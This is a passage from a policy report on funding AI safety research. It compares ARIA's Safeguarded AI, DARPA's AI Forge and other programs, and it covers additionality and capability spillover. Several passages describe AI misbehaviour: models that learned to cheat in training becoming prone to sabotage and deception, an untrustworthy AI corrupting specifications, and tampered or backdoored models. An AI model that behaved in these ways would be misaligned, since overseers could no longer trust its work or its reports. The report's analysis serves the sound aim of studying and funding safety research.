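It is less clear who is in charge now. ARIA still listed Ammann as Programme Director in mid-October 2026. By December 2, nobody on the program's team page had that title, although an older notice there still announced her appointment. The page lists Dalrymple as Technical Advisor and Agustín Martínez Suñé, who has worked on both formal verification and machine learning, as Science and Technology Lead. ARIA doesn't explain the change on the page. The program has about a year left and its teams choose new targets every two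 months, so the public should be able to find out who is making the decisions.

### The revised thesis

Dalrymple had wanted to use proofs to make AI safe. Ammann's thesis partly reverses these roles. Large numbers of AI agents produce the proofs, and the aim is to make software, hardware and eventually physical systems more trustworthy.

Most of the tooling is still aimed at the original technical problems. The theorists are trying to create a common language for many kinds of model, so that a description of a grid's physics can be combined with a description of its control software. ARIA compares this language to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which most business databases still use.

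A second group is building a kind of database for proofs. Existing tools store proofs as text files for people to edit. ARIA wants a system in which thousands of agents can work on their own copies and merge the results. An agent could add a theorem only by supplying a proof that the checker accepts. If two agents' work conflicted, the system would identify the rule they had broken, whereas today's tools usually show only which lines of text differ.

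A third group works on tools for the people who supervise those agents. The checker can verify a million lines of proof, but a person still has to judge whether the specification requires the right thing. These tools might search for an odd case that the specification allows, such as a grid that avoids blackouts because it no longer supplies anyone, and prompt the supervisor to say whether that was intended.

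One open question in the thesis is whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This matters because the program's value depends partly on how reliable and well-behaved those models are. The original design was attractive because it seemed to avoid that dependence. The checker can still verify a proof written by an untrusted AI, but an untrustworthy AI that helps write the specification could do harm that the checker wouldn't detect.

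### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened a £20 million cybersecurity call on May 20, 2026. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, and one red team to attack it. By October it was backing eight projects, and it now gives their total funding as £22 million. ARIA says the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Proofs are more promising for software than for the physical world, because designers decide what software can do. ARIA gives applicants the example of verified software for managing a private network. WireGuard is a widely used way to encrypt connections between computers, but someone still has to decide which computers may connect, issue their keys and remove them when, say, an employee leaves. The team would prove that each device can find or reach only the machines it is allowed to use, including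 after a key changes or a device loses its permission.

The team in this example would also assume, without proof, that WireGuard's encryption works and that the organization has correctly identified its employees. An attacker who persuades the help desk to register a stolen laptop would get in even if the proof were correct. ARIA estimates that only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from purely technical attacks. The rest comes from attacks that depend on methods such as deceiving staff or tampering with suppliers.

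The teams work in eight-week sprints. The red team can watch the blue teams build, so it knows something about their work before it starts its attacks. A typical blue team has two to four people and may spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing.

ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so that outsiders can check what they have proved. The teams own the software, but if they haven't moved toward selling or deploying it within a year of finishing, ARIA can require them to release it or give the commercial rights to someone else. This avoids a weakness of GARD, whose handover depended mostly on one government office. ARIA also judges each project on whether users are likely to adopt its software.

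If the first teams began on September 1 as planned, they finished one sprint in late October and will finish another just before Christmas. ARIA hasn't announced any sprint results. The call for more blue teams was still open in mid-November, with applications reviewed every quarter.

### How quickly AI is taking over verification

The call rests on the hypothesis that AI can make proofs easy enough to produce for ordinary critical software. The evidence for this has become much stronger since ARIA launched the program.

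In 2025 a benchmark of 12,504 specifications tested whether general-purpose AI models could write code and prove that it met each one. According to ARIA's call, the models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verified programming, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean, a language also used for mathematical proofs. The models were given the specifications, so the benchmark did not test whether they could decide what a program should do.

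Another result shows why that work matters. In her letter to applicants, Ammann describes how the organization that develops Lean used an ordinary AI model to rewrite zlib, a data-compression library found on almost every computer. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This property is important, but a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too. A full specification would also require the compressed files to be smaller, at least for typical data.

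The scale then became much larger. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The proofs apply to the compiled code that computers run, and the work exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library. No one could read that much, so confidence in the results has to come from the checker and the specifications.

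Human experts still lead some of the most demanding work. In August 2026 the company Proofcraft (2026) completed the proof that seL4, the operating-system core used in HACMS, prevents one program's secrets from leaking to another on a common type of Arm processor. It had finished the basic correctness proof for that processor in 2024 and a proof that seL4 prevents unauthorized changes in 2025. These proofs establish that the whole core keeps programs apart, while Claude's proofs cover particular security properties, so the pace of the two efforts isn't directly comparable.

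Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning call because companies were going to develop the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA may soon have to decide whether the same is true of software verification, which companies are now doing too. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes several more of these companies, including Harmonic, whose AI agent found and fixed bugs in an arithmetic library and proved that a faster version was equivalent. If a blue team is proving something that a commercial model could prove next spring, ARIA should move the team to another target.

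The eight-week sprints make this easier. Good targets would remain difficult even when proofs are easy to produce. For example, ARIA points out that manufacturers usually describe a processor's behavior in prose documents that are hundreds of pages long and can be ambiguous. Before anyone can prove that software is safe on such a processor, someone has to turn the document into exact mathematics and resolve the ambiguities. A better model also won't be enough to get a hospital or a water company to install verified software.

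### What exists and what is due

The program's results so far are mostly theory and groundwork. By August 2026, ARIA had listed seven of the 22 theory projects as closed and 15 as active. Together, the projects are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Two theorists funded by the program, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system into one for the whole. A proof about a national grid would need something like this, because nobody could analyze the entire grid at once.

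ARIA's featured application is in medicine supply. A team led by the startup HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modeled mathematically how drugs move through it, and identified where AI could help most. The team is now working with companies to develop and test products. This is useful preparation, but ARIA has not reported any AI system running a supply chain with a proof of safety.

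The program ends in late 2027. By then ARIA expects to have an open-source toolkit and several pieces of verified security software that have withstood the red team's attacks. The contracts for the toolkit's software and user interfaces included a go/no-go decision after a year, so ARIA should be able to say which teams passed. When it published its revised thesis, ARIA was still working out who would maintain the toolkit after the program. It was also considering another call for applications in 2027, which would leave the new teams very little time.

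### Flexibility or retreat

ARIA can reasonably present these changes as the ARPA model working well. When it saw that the case for the £18 million award no longer held, it stopped the competition within days and moved the money to work that still seemed valuable. A conventional funder might have made the award because it had promised to, then waited three years for a report. ARIA also honored existing contracts, explained its decisions publicly, and put the cybersecurity money out to open competition rather than giving it automatically to the existing teams.

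A less flattering reading is that the program gave up its original safety aim and kept the name. In 2024 ARIA wanted to change how the world deploys powerful AI, and now it wants to make important software harder to hack. These aims overlap, since stolen AI models and attacks by AI agents are real dangers, and some of the new projects may help contain such agents. But a secure network doesn't prevent a powerful AI system from giving harmful advice or using its authorized access to pursue the wrong goal.

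The first reading fits dropping the machine-learning call, which changed how ARIA would reach its goal, and the second fits replacing the applications, which changed the goal itself. When the program changed managers, ARIA said the program's core mission was still to build "a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI". The toolkit did remain, but it was originally a means of getting powerful AI behind gatekeepers, and the revised thesis no longer relies on that happening.

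Giving up the aim may still have been right. If companies will sell powerful models without gatekeepers and governments won't require them, a successful demonstration on a power grid might have done little beyond impressing engineers. Verified software could reduce a danger that is already growing. But working examples are one of the few things that might persuade a government to require gatekeepers, and cancelling the physical trials made such examples less likely. ARIA plans to return to physical systems as its tools improve, but has given no date for a full trial.

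A program manager could make this kind of change easier to judge by listing, in the first thesis, the program's assumptions about the outside world and what should happen if each one fails. Safeguarded AI's list might have included "AI companies will keep their most dangerous models off the open market". When that assumption failed, ARIA could have reviewed its plan for the unspent money as if it were a proposal for a new program. The cybersecurity work might well have been approved, but ARIA would have had to compare it with other ways of making AI safer, including ones that don't involve proofs.

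## Funding work that needs frontier AI companies: AI Forge and other arrangements

ARIA could steer Safeguarded AI toward problems that companies weren't already solving. Other safety research needs the companies' involvement, because a few of them, usually called frontier AI companies, own the most capable models and much of the computing power needed to train them, and employ many of the people who understand the models best. An agency can stop paying a contractor that ignores its instructions, but this doesn't threaten a company that doesn't need the money.

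### What outsiders can't reach

How much access to a model researchers need depends on what they study. For example, the four academics who want to build a lie detector for chatbots need only a paid account to count how often a model gives false answers. To detect lies from the model's internal activity, they have to record that activity while it answers. To show that a particular pattern of activity causes a lie, they have to alter the pattern and see whether the answer changes. Companies have good reason to refuse the last two kinds of access, because they could help a rival copy the model.

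The academics could do all of this on a model that anyone can download, and that is a sensible place to start. But a detector that works on that model may fail on a company's newest one, and only the company can check whether it does.

HACMS had a similar problem because only Boeing's engineers could see the helicopter's software. But Boeing was funded to work on the program, and the Pentagon was one of its biggest customers. A few million dollars of research money gives an AI company much less reason to cooperate.

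Computing power is easier to get. In October 2026 the White House announced a consortium of 15 universities that will build and share large computing facilities. *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (Gregory, 2026) reports that the universities have already invested $1 billion between them. The consortium should help academics train and study open models, but it won't give them access to private ones.

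Governments can also offer companies the prospect of later business. Companies contribute to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a large AI research effort, in the hope of future revenue (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). This can bring in resources that a research budget couldn't buy. But companies will probably contribute the most to work that could lead to sales, and searching for faults in their own products seldom leads to any.

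### How AI Forge began

AI Forge is the main American attempt to solve this problem. The White House chose AI Forge's subjects in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, when it told DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models.

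In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. They agreed on a list of research problems, which DARPA published in June in its report *AI Forge* as 15 "critical challenges", five for each subject. DARPA promises a new version of the report every six months.

Several of the partners have since changed their names. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That is probably why NIST's center is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Pentagon's AI office, another sponsor, is now the Super Intelligence Office. DARPA and NSF have kept their names.

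DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for some of them, such as stopping an AI agent from carrying secrets between networks with different levels of classification. It is less convincing for others, such as finding out why an agent went wrong after hours of work. Any company that sells AI agents wants to know this because its customers will ask.

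One of DARPA's interpretability challenges is to find the cause of such a failure without seeing inside the model, even though the mistake may have come hundreds of steps before anyone noticed a problem. Other interpretability challenges involve looking inside, including one that requires proof of which internal mechanisms cause a decision. That is a stricter standard than most of DARPA's earlier program on explanation applied. The research on AI control covers ways to keep AI systems within the limits people set and to correct them when they stray. The robustness challenges go beyond GARD's altered pictures to include attackers that are themselves AI systems and can probe a target thousands of times a second.

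The challenges are research questions without the numerical targets that GARD had, but a manager could add some. For the challenge about an agent that fails after hours of work, testers could plant one mistake in each of 200 long records of agents' actions. A method would pass if it found the planted mistake in at least 80% of the records and rarely flagged a harmless step.

### How a university gets the money

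AI Forge pays for "Project Ventures", university-led research projects lasting up to a year. In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, listed awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several expected each year. The first round capped awards at $1.5 million, including overhead but not computing costs, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform.

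Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program. It issues the call for proposals and passes the applications to a Governing Council, which picks teams to present at a "Pitch Day". The council then chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university. At the end of the year, the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

Each university can submit only one five-page proposal per round, so the four academics would have to win an internal competition at their university before entering the national one. The project's leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, which rules out some of the people best qualified for the work, though other foreign researchers can join a team with approval.

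The money is reasonable for a year's work. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) covers a long-running defense program whose grants average $7.5 million over five years, which is also $1.5 million a year. But five years is long enough to train a doctoral student from start to finish, while an AI Forge team that needs four months to hire a researcher loses a third of its time.

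### Who is in charge

AI Forge keeps much of the ARPA model. Projects are short and risky, outside teams compete for them, and each project must address a problem chosen in advance. DARPA has also appointed a program manager, Matthew Marge. He explains in the program's announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), that companies have large models and computing power, universities have deep research and future talent, and some risky work needs both.

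Marge has less authority than a typical DARPA manager, at least on paper. The White House picked the subjects, workshop participants agreed on the challenges, and the council chooses the teams. NSF describes a forum of companies, universities and government that will "identify, fund and manage" the research. The published rules don't specify who sits on the council, whether Marge can overrule it, or who can stop a project partway through. They also don't mention an independent test and evaluation team.

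A good argument for sharing authority like this is that a company is more likely to lend its models to a program it helped design, and to use the results. The forum also gives the research possible users from the start. GovSignals lists about a dozen government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and IARPA, whereas the office that took over GARD's tools didn't exist until three years after GARD began. The projects' results should be open source, so any company could adopt them.

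A drawback of AI Forge is that it has brought back the committee that the ARPA model was meant to avoid, and companies could end up judging research that might embarrass them. DARPA told universities that it expected to share their submissions with advisers from frontier AI companies once those companies had joined the forum. An academic planning to expose a weakness in one company's model might reasonably soften the proposal.

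Two changes would help. Companies could advise on whether a project is feasible and what access it needs, without voting on studies of their own products. Marge could also choose one or two projects in each round himself. If those did as well as the council's choices, as happened when ARPA-E's managers overruled their reviewers, DARPA would have a good reason to let him choose more.

### What the companies offer

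AI Forge's weakest point may be the access it can provide. DARPA tells companies that taking part will improve their credibility on national security and let them draw on the country's best university researchers. They may value both, but neither obliges them to do anything. CAISSI can't compel them either, since it works with developers through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

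In the first round, researchers were to use models and computing power through the cloud, and applicants had to estimate how many "compute or model credits" they would need. Credits for a commercial model normally let the holder send it questions and read its answers. That is enough to investigate an agent's failure from the outside, but not to trace a decision to its cause inside the model. Unless a company agrees to give more access, teams studying what happens inside models will have to use open ones, which they could have done without AI Forge.

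### Progress by December 2026

AI Forge doesn't appear to have announced any funded projects by early December 2026. Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request by the June 22 deadline. The first round of applications had closed by late August, when GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Riverside notifies winners directly and pays them through subcontracts, so some projects may have started without a public announcement.

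The research agenda has advanced faster than the funding. By late November the forum had published a second set of challenges, listed in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The new set has nine challenges, down from 15, and adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The forum had promised to release the next timetable on October 23, but a month later its website still listed that date as upcoming.

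Frequent revision makes sense in a field that changes this quickly, and Safeguarded AI might have benefited from it. But the list will change twice before a one-year project ends. If the first revision drops a team's challenge, the council should say whether it still wants the result. Otherwise the team may spend its last six months on challenges from the new list in the hope of another award.

DARPA can move faster than this. At its December 2024 pitch day on AI and biotechnology, 77 teams presented and 42 won awards, and DARPA used the event to show that it could sign agreements the same day. AI Forge has more parties to satisfy. In its request to universities, DARPA asked whether they had ever signed a subcontract within 30 days of selection, so it evidently expected paperwork to be a problem.

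### Four alternatives

**Scaling Trust** is the closest to a classic ARPA program. ARIA is spending nearly £50 million on technology that would let AI agents deal with one another securely on people's behalf. For example, if your agent books a builder through the builder's agent, each side needs some assurance that the other's agent is what it claims to be and won't leak private information.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams building tools for this. One is working on watermarks in robots' movements, and another on agents that check security protocols for flaws. Two more teams work on theory, including models that learn to supply a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA plans to test the tools in a competition where agents face deliberate attacks. New teams can apply at any time, and ARIA makes awards every quarter.

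Most of Scaling Trust's work concerns the software around a model, so the program doesn't need a company's permission to examine the model's internals and is more independent than AI Forge. This focus also limits what researchers can discover, because securing the channel between two agents doesn't show whether either one has learned to deceive its owner.

**The Alignment Project**, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, funds research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It opened in July 2025 with about £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, along with cloud computing from Amazon. In February 2026 the British government put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced the first 60 grants, to teams in eight countries. Those grants came almost seven months after the fund opened, so AI Forge's pace isn't unusual for a new program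 with many partners.

Spreading the money over 60 projects suits a subject where nobody knows which approach will work. It also suits mathematicians and economists, who may need only time and a modest amount of computing. But no manager has to make the projects fit together. Taking money from AI companies also raises a concern similar to the one about AI Forge's council, though milder. The institute can reduce this concern by keeping donors out of choosing projects.

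**Philanthropic grants** can be the quickest option. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research and asked applicants to start with a 300-word outline. A foundation can fund researchers who are foreign, unknown or critical of government policy without a minister's approval. But a few donors supply much of the money, so an idea they dislike may not get funded elsewhere. Some donors also own shares in AI companies. A foundation has little to offer a company in return for access.

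**A focused research organization** is a nonprofit with its own full-time scientists and engineers, set up to solve one technical problem, usually over about five years and with tens of millions of dollars. This is the best arrangement for building something large that universities won't reward and companies won't share, such as a public collection of several hundred large models with known hidden faults. TrojAI's testers would have found such a collection very useful.

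Such an organization is expensive to start and hard to redirect. If its goal turns out to be wrong, its board has to lay off staff, whereas an ARPA manager can end a few contracts. NSF's new X-Labs are similar but publicly funded. Each can receive up to $50 million a year, according to Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a commercial guide to grants. One of the topics so far is quantum systems, and a safety lab would need its own topic.

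| Arrangement | Money | Timing | Access to company models | Who picks the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5m per project in the first round, plus computing | One-year projects, new rounds about every six months | Through the cloud | A council |
| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50m in total | Awards every quarter | Little needed | ARIA's program manager, with the chief executive's approval |
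| Alignment Project | £27m by February 2026, up to £1m per grant at launch | First grants after almost seven months | Cloud computing, but no promise of access inside models | The AI Security Institute and its partners |
| Philanthropic grants | From thousands of dollars to millions | Sometimes weeks | Whatever the researchers can negotiate | The foundation's staff |
| Focused research organization | Tens of millions of dollars | About five years | Whatever its leaders can negotiate | Its leaders, within one agreed goal |

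*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that the government hire the experts itself, in a federally funded laboratory under the Commerce Department. A permanent laboratory could keep the expertise that short programs lose. It would still need the companies' agreement to study their models, unless it trained comparable ones at enormous cost.

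### Choosing an arrangement

The lie detector could pass through several of these arrangements. While it is only an idea, a foundation is probably the best funder, because the four academics need perhaps $200,000 and a quick answer. If the early results are puzzling, the Alignment Project could pay for the theory. Once the detector works on open models, the main question is whether it works on a company's best model. AI Forge would be the right place to test that, provided it can get a company to give access to the model. If several rival detectors exist by then, a classic ARPA program with an independent test team could compare them. A focused research organization makes sense only if everyone agrees on the method and someone has to turn it into a tool that thousands of people can rely on.

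Scaling Trust wouldn't fund the detector unless it helped agents deal with each other safely. But the program's quarterly awards and shared competition are worth copying wherever researchers can do the work without special access.

Whichever route they take, the researchers should get the company's promise of access in writing before the project starts. The agreement should name the version of the model, specify how much access they will have to its internals, and require the company to keep that version available until the project ends, since the company may otherwise retire it halfway through. It should also let the researchers publish unfavorable results, perhaps after a short delay so that the company can fix a dangerous flaw.

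A company that won't let outside researchers see its model's internal activity could run their detector itself and return only the scores, much as NIST ran TrojAI's sealed detectors on hidden models. Because the company would then be testing its own product, an independent body such as CAISI should choose the test questions and watch the test. If the company refuses this too, the program manager should switch the project to open models and tell the eventual users that nobody has tested the detector on the model they plan to buy.

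## Judging what a program added to safety

A finished program usually leaves its funder with plenty of numbers, such as papers published, tools released and test scores. To find out what the program did for safety, the funder has to ask four questions:

1. Did the program meet its own target?
2. Did anyone use the result?
3. Would the result have come anyway?
4. Did it reduce a risk that matters?

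A program can pass one of these tests and fail the next. A team might build an excellent detector for tampered AI models that no buyer uses. Or it might build one that every buyer uses, when a company was already about to release a similar detector for free.

### Why scores and papers aren't enough

A leaderboard score measures how well a method did on the program's own test, and little else. For example, Reese and colleagues conclude that TrojAI achieved its core objectives, but a buyer who hears only that might trust the detectors too much. The testers found that many detectors worked well on new model designs but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate (a setting that controls how quickly a model changes during training).

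Published papers are evidence that peers thought the work worth publishing, and citations are evidence that other researchers noticed it. To learn whether anyone outside research used a result, the funder should look for a decision the result changed, such as an official rejecting a model or an engineer replacing a component.

ARIA defines success for Safeguarded AI narrowly, as producing credible demonstrations before the program ends. It also hopes the program will lead to verified products that users can compare with what they already have, a toolkit that others build on, and a change in what experts believe is possible. Changes in belief are the hardest of these to measure, but HACMS seems to have produced some. When Dalrymple turned Safeguarded AI toward cybersecurity, he cited HACMS as proof that verified software could be made meaningfully secure. HACMS therefore influenced at least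 one later program, but that influence won't improve safety until the later program delivers something.

### Counting only the difference

Additionality is the difference a program made compared with what would have happened without it. Breitenfellner and Gohm (2025), in *Additionality*, give the example of a company that borrows from environmentally minded investors to build wind turbines. If the company would have built the turbines anyway, the investors' money had no additional impact.

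If one researcher doesn't make a discovery, someone else usually makes it later. The essay *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* gives the example of oxygen, which Carl Scheele discovered in 1772 and Joseph Priestley independently in 1774. The discovery was enormously important, but without Scheele it would have come only about two years later.

The same reasoning applies to the imagined £32 million program on detecting tampered models. (All the figures here are invented.) Suppose it delivers a detector at the start of 2030. Buyers use the detector for ten years, and each year it stops them from installing 40 tampered models. The program manager might claim credit for preventing 400 installations, at a cost of £80,000 each.

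But suppose an AI company would have released an equally good detector at the start of 2032. Buyers would have had the same protection from then on without the program. The program made a difference only in 2030 and 2031, so it gets credit for 80 models, at a cost of £400,000 each.

The program also deserves credit for any lasting difference between the two detectors. If the company's version worked best on the company's own models and would have caught only 30 models a year, the public one would catch ten more a year for the remaining eight years. That adds 80 models, for a total of 160.

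The funder has to estimate when the company would have acted without the program. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing on how to prioritize research, recommends comparing the expected outcomes with and without the extra investment. Suppose that without the program, an equally good detector would have had a 50% chance of arriving two years later, a 30% chance of arriving four years later, and a 20% chance of not arriving within the ten years. The expected lead is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10, or 4.2 years, which is worth 168 models.

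After a program ends, the people who ran it have an incentive to believe that nobody else would have done the work. The agency should therefore collect estimates before the launch, which would cost almost nothing. It could ask ten outside researchers, including some at AI companies, when they would expect the result if the program didn't exist, and publish their answers when the program ends.

### When AI companies are moving fast

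A program's lead can shrink while the program is running. Suppose progress speeds up and the company can release its detector 18 months earlier than expected. The program's lead falls from two years to six months, and its credit falls from 80 models to 20, even though it delivered what it promised.

| When an equally good detector would have arrived anyway | Tampered models credited to the program | Cost per model |
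|---|---|---|
| Not within ten years | 400 | £80,000 |
| Two years after the program's | 80 | £400,000 |
| Six months after | 20 | £1.6 million |
| Before the program's | 0 | – |

AI systems may now be shortening these leads by doing safety research themselves. Anthropic had AI systems develop methods for correcting ten known kinds of alignment failure, and gave 28 experienced researchers the same task. The best AI-developed methods did better than the researchers' methods. The researchers had at most eight hours, so the experiment doesn't show that AI could replace a three-year program. But the failures were well understood and had benchmarks, which also makes a problem suitable for an ARPA-style program. A program's lead may therefore disappear fastest on the targets that are easiest to score. I expect leads to last longer on work that depends on access to private models or on persuading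 a hospital to change how it buys software.

Faster progress doesn't always make a program less valuable. If attackers also speed up and tamper with four times as many models, a six-month lead is worth 80 models again. The company may also have built its detector only because the program had shown that the method worked. In that case, the program deserves more credit, because the company would have acted much later without it. DARPA hopes AI Forge will have this effect, and the program's stated aim includes making hard problems less risky for companies to invest in.

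### When safety research makes AI more capable

Capability spillover is a possible drawback of a safety program, but Dalrymple, the first manager of Safeguarded AI, welcomed it. In his interview with ARIA, he said that AI companies were eager for hard new tasks to train their next models on. They could use the program's open-source toolkit to improve their models' formal reasoning. He called this a "win-win" because models that were better at proofs would also make the toolkit more valuable.

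The argument that this helps safety has four steps:

1. AI agents write software faster than people can check it, so people need a way to verify what the agents produce.
2. A proof checker is harder to cheat than an ordinary test, because a proof has to cover every case and a test covers only some.
3. Models that train with a proof checker will therefore earn fewer rewards for cheating, and will be less likely to develop bad habits that spread to other tasks.
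4. Those models will help people build more trustworthy systems.

The need for verification is hard to dispute. The claim about cheating is right but incomplete, because a model can still exploit a badly written specification. There is some evidence that cheating spreads. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper on AI alignment from a Washington think tank, describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training became more prone to sabotage and deception elsewhere. But companies would use proofs for only part of a model's training, so the model could still learn to cheat in the rest. The last step also requires customers to ask for proofs, which most software buyers have never done.

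The argument that the toolkit speeds up the race between AI companies also has four steps:

1. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks.
2. This training needs tasks that a computer can grade reliably, and the toolkit would supply more of them.
3. Practice at proofs will also make models better at other work, such as programming and AI research.
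4. More capable models will then arrive sooner, leaving less time to make them safe, and rival companies will hurry to keep up.

CNAS supports the claim about reinforcement learning, which it says has driven a growing share of progress since late 2024. The step about supply is the weakest. Companies' models were already producing proofs on a huge scale in 2026, more than a year before ARIA's toolkit is due, so companies evidently don't need ARIA to train models on proofs. Skill at proofs plausibly carries over to other work, but nobody seems to have measured how much this toolkit would contribute.

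If companies can already train their models on proofs, the toolkit will do little to speed up the race or make training more honest. Its most distinctive contribution to safety is probably its tools for inspecting specifications and assumptions. These tools are more useful to the people checking an AI system than to the company training it. The spillover from Safeguarded AI looks small, and smaller than it would have looked when the program began in 2024.

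Safety research can also increase danger by making people more willing to use AI. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on AI in national security. As models improve, agencies will want to give them more data and authority, and confidence in their alignment would remove a reason not to. If a new method halves an AI agent's failure rate, and its users respond by giving it four times as many dangerous jobs, the number of failures doubles. A funder should therefore look at total harm as well as the failure rate.

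### Whose safety the work serves

DARPA and IARPA funded four of the five programs in this comparison, mainly so that soldiers and intelligence analysts could rely on their systems. That aim partly overlaps with preventing a loss of human control over AI. DARPA's AI Forge report, for example, calls for ways to contain an AI agent on the assumption that it can't be trusted, and for tests that look for deception and drifting goals. Both would benefit anyone who uses AI agents.

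DARPA's aims differ from those of someone mainly worried about losing control of AI when control gets in the way of a mission. DARPA wants containment "without degrading mission effectiveness", and it holds that the military benefits of AI systems that keep learning while in use outweigh the risks. Someone mainly worried about loss of control might ban such systems, because a model that keeps changing may stop behaving as it did in testing. Even a weapon that always obeys its operator can be dangerous to other people.

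Military users also want AI that can keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help use force when authorized. CNAS considers this a harder alignment problem than training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, because the deception must not spread to situations where it isn't authorized.

A company and a military customer can both want reliable AI but disagree about what reliability requires. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a deal with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the partnership had broken down and defense officials were threatening to label the company a "supply chain risk". CNAS attributes the dispute partly to different views about reliability and alignment.

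In a paper supported by Coefficient Giving, which also funds safety research, CNAS argues that DARPA, IARPA and the National Science Foundation should fund alignment research because AI companies are competing too hard to invest enough in it themselves. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, welcomes that program as a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems.

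The company AE Studio similarly argued in *AICRAFT*, its 2026 announcement of a small DARPA-funded project, that a military has a strong reason to pay for alignment because it can't deploy a system that pursues hidden objectives. The project offered six alignment researchers two weeks of engineers' time each to test a risky idea.

Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist, objected in the comments on that announcement. He considers militaries the worst possible misusers of AI, and thinks the point of aligning military AI is to be able to make it as dangerous as possible. He wants AI to have firm moral principles, including a commitment to peace and lawful behavior.

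Mike Vaiana, who helped announce the project, replied that DARPA was paying for it as basic research, the same category as National Science Foundation grants. But that category may be less separate from military aims than he suggests. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines 7,187 documents from Pentagon funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023. One fellowship defined basic research as work with no specific application in mind, but required it to be relevant to national security. An Army call suggested that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery. The study doesn't cover what researchers went on to do, so it can't show how often the calls steered research toward military uses.

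Another commenter argued that the Pentagon will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help, and that the systems will be worse if they refuse. This claim about additionality depends on whether unreliability would otherwise hold the Pentagon back. It once did, at least in research. Widder and colleagues found funding calls from 2017 and 2018 that described the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several calls barred applicants from using it. Fixing the problem then might have removed an obstacle to military AI. By January 2026, however, the Pentagon had accepted in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If it will deploy imperfect systems anyway, the case for helping to improve them is stronger.

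Some critics fear that the military will also lower safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper from the AI Now Institute, warns of a "race to the bottom" in how national security agencies assess AI risk. It argues that AI models should have to meet the risk thresholds already established for other safety-critical and defense systems.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) takes a position between these camps. It wants militaries to spend their AI research money on making systems predictable, robust and safe, to share the results with civilian researchers, and to keep machine learning out of decisions to kill. Similar conditions might also attract more applicants. In a survey by Georgetown University's CSET, AI professionals were more willing to take Pentagon money if it funded only basic research. Worry about how the Pentagon would use their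 work was among the main reasons for refusing.

A useful test is whether a result would still be worth having if the military never used it. Openly published proof methods pass, because civilian engineers can use them to protect cars and medical devices. A secret method for making a drone follow orders would fail because, although it might prevent some accidents, people outside the military couldn't use it to keep control of their own AI systems.

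### Five programs compared

In this table, "unknown" means there isn't enough public evidence to judge. It appears most often in the last two columns, partly because none of the agencies seems to have published a forecast of what would happen without its program.

| Program | Met its own target? | Did anyone use the result? | Would it have come anyway? | Reduced a risk that matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
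| HACMS | Yes. The red team couldn't break the verified parts it assessed | Yes, on satellites and convoy trucks. How widely is unknown | Unknown. seL4 already existed, but other funders had left a gap | Yes, for remote hacking of the vehicles tested. It didn't address AI that pursues the wrong goal |
| XAI | Partly. Some explanations helped users and others didn't | Researchers use its measures. Use by analysts is unknown | Unknown. The field was already growing | Unknown |
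| TrojAI | Mostly, for detection. Reliable removal remains unsolved | Researchers use its datasets. Use by agencies is unknown | Unknown | Unknown. There has been no known major attack to prevent |
| GARD | Unknown. DARPA's program page gives no scores against the targets | Yes. A Pentagon testing program adopted its tools | Unknown. IBM's library of attacks came first | Unknown. There is no public example of a military system that became safer |
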